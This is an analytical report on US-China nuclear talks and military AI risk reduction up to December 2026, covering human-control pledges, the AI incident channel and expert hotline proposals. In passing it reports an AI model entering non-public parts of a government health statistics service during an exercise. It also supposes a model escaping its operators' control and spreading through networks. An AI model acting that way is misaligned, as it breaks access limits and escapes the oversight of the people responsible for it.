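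In 2001 the Bush administration had strategic stability removed from the agenda of the Monterey conference, leaving topics such as non-proliferation. The conference continued until 2016. In September 2018 the United States imposed sanctions, including visa bans, on the PLA's Equipment Development Department and its leaders for buying Russian military equipment. According to Li, the department and its subordinate units are important sources of expertise for the nuclear dialogues.

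Li's history is good evidence against the idea that China has always refused to open its nuclear facilities, and it helps explain why Chinese officials care about reciprocity. But Li was a participant and gives only one side's complaints. If American officials believed that China had stolen warhead designs, they had a reason to stop laboratory exchanges, whether or not they were right. Li's history also cannot explain why China suspended the talks in 2024, when Washington was asking for more of them.

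### Test sites and quiet talks in 2026

In February 2026 the United States accused China of conducting nuclear explosive tests, which China rejected. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*, this was Washington's first direct accusation that China had violated its obligations as a signatory of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. The Star Tribune reported that Christopher Yeaw, a US assistant secretary of state, said China had also refused to allow seismic stations as close to its Lop Nur test site as the United States allows to its own site in Nevada.

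The two governments nonetheless held quiet talks in 2026 about China's growing arsenal and the alleged test, which Washington dates to June 2020. The Arms Control Association's *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (2026) also reports that officials from the five NPT nuclear-weapon states met in New York in the week of 5 October to discuss their doctrines and forces. None of the governments has described the results.

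In the same week, CNN reported that Washington and Beijing had discussed visits to each other's nuclear sites. According to CNA's *US and China discuss reciprocal visits to nuclear sites* (2026), China had first raised the idea, and the discussions covered national laboratories. Such visits would revive the exchanges of the 1990s and make them reciprocal. But on 9 October senior Chinese officials denied to the Arms Control Association that China had proposed the visits. Guancha had called the reported idea consistent with Chinese policy, noting that in March China took diplomats from nearly 20 countries to a retired nuclear facility in Chongqing. A tour of a retired site would have revealed little about China's present forces.

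Better monitoring could help settle the dispute over testing. On 1 May France, the United Kingdom and the United States proposed that the five states discuss ways to detect tests of any size. But in October 2025 Trump had ordered the United States to resume nuclear testing (Peach 2026), and the American mission to the UN later called the norm against testing "an illusion". Sun Xiaobo, head of arms control at China's foreign ministry, told a UN committee on 8 October that the consensus against testing "must not be challenged", according to China Daily's *China urges stronger arms control cooperation* (2026).

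Beijing could fairly object to accepting American monitoring proposals while Washington disparages the treaty they are meant to support. But if China has not tested a nuclear weapon, as it is accused of doing, closer seismic stations would also help it disprove the accusation without exposing any of its missiles.

Unofficial contacts are steadier than official ones. NTI, an American group that works to reduce nuclear risks, held a dialogue in China in July on protecting nuclear materials, although official engagement on the subject had stopped (NTI, 2026). In November, former senior American officials met Chinese experts and former officials in Beijing to discuss fail-safe reviews, in which a country looks for ways its nuclear weapons could be used by accident, by mistake or without permission. NTI (2026) reports that the participants worked on principles for such reviews. China could carry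 one out without sharing its findings, so the usual objection to transparency would not apply. But the participants attended in a personal capacity and could not commit their governments.

### The Shenzhen declaration

The declaration that Xi, Trump and Putin issued on 19 November 2026 has four numbered points, only one of which concerns nuclear weapons. That point is two sentences long. The leaders reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", and said their countries would "conduct a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks" and on stopping the spread of nuclear weapons. The full text, published by Xinhua as *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), gives no date, agenda or level of representation for the dialogue. Its opening paragraph commits the leaders to "maintaining strategic stability" but does not define the term.

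The promise of a three-way dialogue matters more than the other sentence, which repeats a formula that Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev endorsed in 1985 and the five nuclear-weapon states adopted in January 2022. Russia invaded Ukraine the following month, so a nuclear-armed state's endorsement of the formula alone is little assurance of how it will behave.

Before the meeting, Xi said that "every effort must be made to prevent nuclear war", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin conclude historic summit* (2026). He also called for the eventual destruction of all nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association noted that he did not repeat China's usual demand that the United States and Russia make deep cuts before it takes part in arms control.

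This may not be a sign that Beijing is becoming more flexible. On the morning of the summit, Trump told Fox News that when he asks the Chinese to stop building nuclear weapons, they offer to stop but ask whether he will reduce the American arsenal by 2,000 weapons. If he described the exchange accurately, China was still making the demand in private. Xi may have left it out because he was hosting the meeting, or because a dialogue on risks does not require anyone to reduce their weapons.

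A cut of 2,000 would leave the United States with about 1,700 stockpiled warheads, still more than twice as many as China has. The figure would give negotiators something specific to discuss, unlike the general demand for "deep" cuts. But it comes from a casual remark by Trump, and China has not confirmed it.

The German Marshall Fund's *The Trump-Xi-Putin Trilateral* (2026) describes a dialogue on risks as much more achievable than arms reductions. The subjects it suggests are crisis communication, doctrine, new technologies and each country's worries about the others' nuclear testing. In May, Chatham House had suggested space as a subject, because the United States and China could discuss Golden Dome and Chinese space weapons without mentioning the size of their arsenals.

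In the first official follow-up, on 20 November, Russia's deputy foreign minister Sergei Ryabkov said there were no grounds to expect a formal dialogue on nuclear arms control, either with the United States alone or among the three countries. The Russian newspaper Kommersant reports that he still thought the summit might bring detailed discussion closer. Ryabkov was speaking about arms control, so less formal talks on risks remain possible.

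China has also given little sign of what comes next. On 8 December a reporter asked Mao Ning about a UN conference on banning nuclear weapons. She said China shared the goal of eliminating them but that disarmament had to proceed step by step and preserve strategic stability. Xinhua's account of her answer does not mention the three-way dialogue. The three governments do not appear to have announced a date for its first meeting.

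### Selective restraint or delay

One interpretation of this record is that China's restraint is real but selective, and that it accepts general principles and measures that do not expose its weapons but refuses those that might help a stronger rival. No first use and the laboratory visits of the early 1990s support this interpretation because both came long before the present buildup, so they cannot have begun as cover for it.

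The other interpretation is that China talks to gain time while it builds more nuclear weapons. It has declared no ceiling for its arsenal, it left American proposals on risk reduction unanswered in early 2024, and the dialogue it agreed to in Shenzhen has no deadline. It also claims credit for modest steps. Rodgers and colleagues report that Chinese diplomats at the 2026 NPT conference cited the 2024 launch notice as evidence of transparency, although all five countries they name as recipients had criticised China's handling of it.

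China was also secretive when its arsenal was small and growing slowly, so a wish to delay cannot be the original reason for its reluctance. But the buildup has given it a new reason to avoid talks about numbers, because a limit agreed now could leave many of its new silos empty. Other nuclear-armed states are also investing more in deterrence than in cooperation, according to Perry World House (2026), a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, which notes that France announced plans in March to enlarge its arsenal.

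Launch notices fit neither interpretation well, because a firm promise to give Washington 24 hours' notice would not slow China's buildup or help anyone find a Chinese missile. China's launch notification agreement with Russia suggests that politics is the better explanation. Beijing appears to make regular arrangements with a partner but decide case by case what to tell a rival. This limits how much the notices reduce risk, because a rival is more likely than a partner to mistake a test for an attack.

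Selective restraint explains China's declarations and unofficial dialogues better than delay does, but delay explains more of its refusal to discuss the size of its arsenal. If China's restraint is selective, it should be willing to use the Shenzhen dialogue to promise the United States regular launch notices while relations are good, even if it still refuses to discuss numbers. If it is playing for time, it will probably keep the meetings general until it has filled its silos, and may then become more interested in limits that would stop the United States from responding.

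## Whether China pursues risk reduction in military AI

Since 2024, China has agreed to more with Washington on artificial intelligence than on nuclear weapons. It has accepted human control over the use of nuclear weapons, a government dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents. None of these agreements limits weapons, and China has often declined to support more detailed texts in larger forums.

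### China's positions at the UN and the military AI summits

China set out its official position in a December 2021 paper for a UN conference on conventional weapons. In it, China warned that military AI could deepen strategic miscalculation, escalate conflicts and damage "global strategic balance and stability" (Lonergan 2026, *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*). China also asked countries, especially major powers, not to seek absolute military advantage through AI. The position has changed little since. In June 2026 Shen Jian, China's disarmament ambassador, told a UN meeting in Geneva that military AI could affect strategic stability and that weapons should remain under human control.

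China's position on autonomous weapons is less strict than it sounds. At UN talks in Geneva in 2018, it supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, though not on developing them. But it defined such weapons by five features, including having no human control from start to finish and being impossible to stop once started. A drone that chose and attacked its own targets would fall outside the ban if its operator could call it back. Few armies would want a weapon they could not stop, so the ban would barely restrict the PLA.

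China's choices since 2023 are easier to judge beside American ones.

| Date | Text | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | Call to action from the military AI summit in The Hague | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| December 2023 | UN resolution on autonomous weapons | Abstained | In favour |
| September 2024 | Blueprint from the Seoul summit | Did not endorse | Endorsed |
| November 2024 | Statement on human control over nuclear use | Agreed | Agreed |
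| December 2024 | UN resolution on AI in the military domain | In favour | In favour |
| December 2025 | UN resolution on AI in nuclear command | Did not vote in favour | Against |
| February 2026 | Declaration from the summit in A Coruña, Spain | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |
| September 2026 | AI dialogue and incident channel | Agreed | Agreed |

The Hague text set out general principles. The Seoul blueprint was more specific and called for human control over every action critical to informing or carrying out a decision to use nuclear weapons. The word "informing" could cover an AI system that interprets warning data. Two months later, Xi accepted a narrower promise that covered only the decision itself. Beijing may therefore have wanted to avoid any commitment on the use of AI in warning and planning.

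The forum may also have mattered, since American allies organised all three summits and China generally prefers to negotiate such rules at the UN. But this cannot explain why China withheld its vote from the UN resolution on nuclear command. The United States opposed that resolution outright, so China was not unusual among nuclear-armed states in wanting to keep its options open.

### The 2024 statement on human control

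Xi and Biden met in Lima on 16 November 2024 and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". They also said that countries should develop military AI in a "prudent and responsible manner", a phrase China had used in its 2021 paper.

Mennesson and Harjani (2025) of RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, point out that this was a political declaration, not a binding treaty. They also distinguish the decision to use nuclear weapons from nuclear command and control, the larger system that supports it. The table applies that distinction to the main tasks AI could perform.

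| Task | What AI might do | Does the statement require human control? |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | Estimate the chance that an attack is under way | No |
| Advice | Rank possible responses for the leadership | No |
| Targeting | Match missiles to targets | No |
| Decision | Order the use of nuclear weapons | Yes |
| Communication | Route the order to missile units | Unclear |
| Maintenance | Predict which parts will fail | No |

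China would therefore keep its promise even if Xi ordered a launch because of a false AI warning. The promise does rule out a machine that retaliates by itself after an attack has killed the leadership. It has some value, because a government that fears such an attack might want that kind of machine. However, Perry World House observes that governments have found it relatively easy to disavow autonomous nuclear launch but still have not formally committed to renouncing it.

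Outsiders can't check whether either country is keeping the promise. When RSIS compared the two governments' AI policies in October 2025, it found that neither government's policies addressed AI in nuclear command. China's global plan for AI governance, published that July, did not mention military uses. Mennesson and Harjani thought the two countries were unlikely to build on the 2024 statement soon. Their view was too pessimistic about talks, but the agreements announced in 2026 did not mention nuclear command either.

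### The dialogue and the incident channel

On 20 September 2026, days before Xi's visit to the White House, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that could affect national security. The Associated Press report *Bessent* (Sedensky, 2026) notes that Xinhua mentioned only a discussion of issues "relating to AI". *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Washington kept its chip export controls out of the proposal.

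China and the United States announced an agreement after Xi and Trump met on 24 September. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two texts, which are nearly identical.

| | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | US-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-US AI Dialogue |
| Subject | Risks and benefits of SI | Risks and benefits of AI |
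| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

"Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House said the two countries had agreed to use it. The Chinese text, however, kept the ordinary term. The difference would matter only if someone later took the American phrase literally, because most researchers use "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people. A malfunctioning drone would not count as an incident under that definition.

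The largest gap in the agreement is which incidents it covers. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of which incidents a government must report, who would staff the channel or what should happen after a warning. It also describes an incident in June 2026, when an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service during an internal exercise. If the model had entered a Chinese government network, Washington might have considered it a company's mistake and Beijing might have considered it an attack. The published texts do not specify whether American officials should use the channel in such a case.

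In November Bessent described a broader agenda, including the exchange of methods for testing advanced models before release. China's public summary had not listed model testing. Bessent made no commitment to slow AI development, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026). *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik, paraphrased him as saying that the two countries "are establishing" the channel, so it was probably not yet working.

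The promised November exchange probably did not take place as a separate meeting. The governments had announced no date for it by 17 November, and by early December neither appeared to have announced a session of the dialogue. Xi and Trump did discuss AI in Shenzhen on 19 November, and they could count that conversation as the exchange.

### AI on the trade agenda

China's Commerce Ministry said that China and the United States had held their first AI dialogue under their economic and trade consultation mechanism, and that follow-up work from the consultations would continue there (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026)). This is an odd channel for military risks, since neither Scott Bessent nor He Lifeng commands the people who would first notice a malfunctioning weapon. In China, the Foreign Ministry's arms control department, which also handles nuclear weapons, has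 formal responsibility for AI. The United States divides the subject among several agencies.

The arrangement may have a political advantage, though, because both governments badly want the trade talks to continue, whereas Beijing suspended nuclear talks over arms sales to Taiwan. It has survived one modest test. Xi discussed AI with Trump on 19 November, three days after the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips. However, either side could threaten to stop sharing AI warnings to win a dispute over tariffs.

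An AI accident involving weapons would probably require a military channel as well. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety…* (2026) reports that in September the two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. That work may help more in a military emergency than the AI channel, since officers on duty would know about the incident before trade officials did.

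### The Shenzhen pledge

Bessent said on 20 November that Trump and Xi had agreed the previous day on a wider principle of human control. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, quotes him giving two versions of the principle, that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" and that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

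The first promise would require a person to approve each target a drone chooses and each missile a ship's automatic defences fire. The second would let the drone and the defences act without those approvals once a person had ordered the operation. This is much closer to what armed forces already do, but it would also permit fully autonomous fighting in a war over Taiwan as long as a person had started the war.

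The agreement is known mainly from Bessent's account. *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Xi called in Shenzhen for the two countries to keep AI under human control. His call makes some such understanding plausible but does not confirm either version. By 28 November, neither side had explained how the pledge would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

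### What the expert dialogue proposes

The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy have run an unofficial dialogue on AI and national security since 2019. In September 2026 two participants published paired essays in Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*, the American one by Melanie Sisson of Brookings and the Chinese one by Jiang Tianjiao of Fudan. *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (Baptista and Chen, 2026) describes their proposals. The last column of the table below is a judgement about what the other government could realistically observe.

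| Proposal | Proposed by | What it would require | What the other side could see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human authority over cyberattacks | Sisson | Only a person may start an AI-enabled attack on nuclear command or strategically important infrastructure | Perhaps the attack, but not who or what started it |
| Red line on nuclear use | Jiang | AI may not decide independently to use nuclear weapons | Almost nothing |
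| Red line on nuclear command | Jiang | AI may not attack nuclear command systems autonomously | Perhaps an intrusion, but not whether a person ordered it |
| Protected infrastructure | Jiang | Safeguards for energy, finance and healthcare | Disruption, if the safeguards fail |
| Shared definition | Jiang | Agreement on what "meaningful human control" means | The wording, but not daily practice |
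| Military hotline | Jiang | Trained staff on both sides who answer calls about AI incidents | Whether the other side answers |

Sisson's rule and Jiang's second red line are nearly the same, which is encouraging because American and Chinese experts seldom agree this closely about nuclear weapons. But both would still permit a person to order a cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command system. Such an attack could frighten the target into launching, whether a person or a machine had started the attack. A ban on all cyberattacks against nuclear command would reduce the danger more. It would also be easier to enforce in one respect, because the victim would not have to find out whether a human had given the order.

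Jiang wants a shared definition because two governments could use the same words for different levels of automation. For example, both might promise that an officer will approve every cyberattack, but one country's officer might review each attack for ten minutes while the other's approves one every three seconds. Both governments could claim human control, though the second officer is checking almost nothing. A useful definition would have to specify what the officer must know, how long the review must last and whether the officer can stop an attack after approving it.

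The dialogue's American and Chinese teams have each compiled a list of definitions to compare what they mean by the same terms, according to Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms*. The long confusion over "strategic stability" suggests that agreeing on definitions is worth doing before the governments sign anything, even though it is slow and looks trivial.

The military hotline is the easiest proposal to check. Jiang imagines one country's defensive AI responding automatically to suspicious activity and the other country mistaking the response for an attack. The first country could use the hotline to explain that the action was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation. Because China has refused to take American calls in the past, the line would need regular tests and an officer with standing permission to answer.

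Answering the call would solve only part of the problem, because a government that had ordered the attack could also claim it was an accident. The caller would be more believable if it shut the system down during the call or shared enough technical evidence for the other side to trace the fault. Sharing that evidence might reveal how the system worked, which both militaries would resist.

In Brookings' *Steps toward AI governance*, Sisson had earlier distinguished measures that make AI-powered military crises less likely, as red lines mostly do, from those that limit the damage once a crisis begins, which is the main use of a hotline. The hotline is probably the better place to start, because neither military would have to reveal or give up a system. In reply, Xiao argued in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain* that any confidence-building between China and the United States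 on AI governance would require them to move beyond the security dilemma. If Xiao means that trust must come first, that standard is too high, since the Soviet Union and the United States agreed on a hotline within a year of the Cuban missile crisis.

Neither government has publicly endorsed the September proposals. Tsinghua CISS, which helps run the dialogue, has suggested that the official talks begin with misuse of AI by criminals, terrorists and others outside government. This is the least controversial subject, and it has some military value because a hacker could make each government suspect the other. But talks limited to this subject would not address the PLA's own systems.

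### The comparison with the Cold War

Lonergan treats the AI dialogue and channel as confidence-building measures, arguing that they are not arms control because they limit neither country's AI and have no means of verification or enforcement. Confidence-building measures generally rely on transparency, notification and monitoring, according to the Washington think tank CNAS (2021). The September agreement promises notification and perhaps a little transparency, but no monitoring.

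Some Chinese experts favour the Cold War model of risk reduction. In *US and China should learn from the Cold War*, Zhou Bo, a retired PLA senior colonel, urged the United States and China to adopt verifiable confidence-building measures, including on AI. Another text from Tsinghua CISS recommends small practical steps over a grand bargain and cites Cold War hotlines as a precedent.

The closest precedent for the incident channel is the September 1971 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union on reducing the risk of nuclear war. Each promised to tell the other immediately about an accidental or unauthorised incident that might involve a nuclear explosion. They also promised to report unidentified objects detected by their missile warning systems, and signs of interference with those systems, if these could create a risk of nuclear war. They could use the hotline for urgent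 messages.

Unlike the AI channel, the 1971 agreement described when it should be used. It left room for judgement, but an officer who found signs of interference with a warning radar would have known that the agreement applied. China and the United States could adapt the idea without much difficulty by promising to report an AI system that entered the other's nuclear networks, a weapon that attacked without authorisation, or a false warning caused by AI that had led either side to raise its alert level. Beijing would find the last hardest to accept because reporting a false warning would reveal a weakness in China's warning system.

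The 1972 agreement on incidents at sea is a less encouraging comparison. American and Soviet captains promised not to simulate attacks on each other's ships, and their navies met every year to discuss complaints. Crews could photograph a dangerous manoeuvre, but the use of AI leaves no such evidence because a drone steered by software may behave exactly like one steered by a person. Even if China invited American officers to watch an exercise, it could change the software the next day.

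Lonergan also sees new difficulties in the geopolitical setting and the nature of the technology. One is that private companies build much of the most advanced AI. Perry World House thinks this could help as well as hurt, because companies' standards and testing practices are already partly public, so governments could refer to them in an agreement without exposing a secret programme. It also argues that militaries adopt technology slowly, so an agreement reached now would not be obsolete within months. This argument is more convincing for weapons and command systems that take years to introduce than for cyber tools that a unit can update overnight.

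### Why Beijing agrees more readily on AI than on warheads

China may be more willing to negotiate about AI than about nuclear weapons because nothing agreed so far on AI would freeze the gap between it and the United States. In nuclear arms control, China justifies staying out by citing the US arsenal, which has about six times as many warheads as its own. Equal status in AI is a weaker explanation. Bessent calls the two countries the first and second AI powers, but he also thinks Chinese chipmakers are probably many years behind, and Chinese defence scholars often worry that the PLA is behind in AI.

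These agreements also require little of China, which has not had to reveal a system, cancel a contract or admit an inspector. Regular notice of missile launches would also require little, yet China still decides case by case what to tell Washington about them. Modest demands make an agreement possible, but Beijing also needs a reason to want one.

China and the United States both fear accidents, which gives China a reason to pursue risk reduction. Chinese military authors have warned for years that AI could make a crisis uncontrollable, and Tsinghua CISS published an observation that many experts in both countries have similar concerns despite their political differences. Lonergan adds that China sees AI as a possible threat to the party's rule as well as to international security. A model that escaped its operators' control and spread through Chinese networks would alarm Beijing even if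 it had no connection to the United States.

The Chinese suspicion that safety measures encourage American risk-taking is also a much weaker reason to oppose them in military AI. A system that may malfunction at any time is a poor way to send a message, so Beijing gains little by leaving that risk in place.

China also wants to lead in writing global rules for AI. RSIS notes that Chinese policy emphasises governance and international norms, while American policy has emphasised winning the race. In Shenzhen, Xi urged coordination on safety while Trump opposed global regulation. As long as Washington refuses global rules, China can support them and look responsible without having to follow any. This explains Chinese speeches and UN diplomacy fairly well, but is a weaker explanation for the incident channel because the Americans proposed it.

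The best explanation for the limits of China's cooperation is that Beijing avoids commitments that would really constrain it. It accepted human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons but not the Seoul blueprint's wider language, and the ban it supported on autonomous weapons would cover almost none of these weapons. It also insists that AI safety must not become a pretext for technological barriers, and it continues to buy AI for targeting and command. In September, China's state security minister, Chen Yixin, wrote that AI had moved from a supporting role on the battlefield to a key one.

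Much the same is true of Washington. Trump has warned that broad restraints could give China an advantage, and Lawfare points out that American governments like non-binding measures partly because they do not need congressional approval. Both governments probably negotiated because they feared accidents, but their reluctance to limit their own forces has kept the agreements vague. A list of incidents that each side must report would test whether they can go further, because it would require them to admit failures without giving up any weapons. Trump and Xi could ask for such a list when they meet at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.
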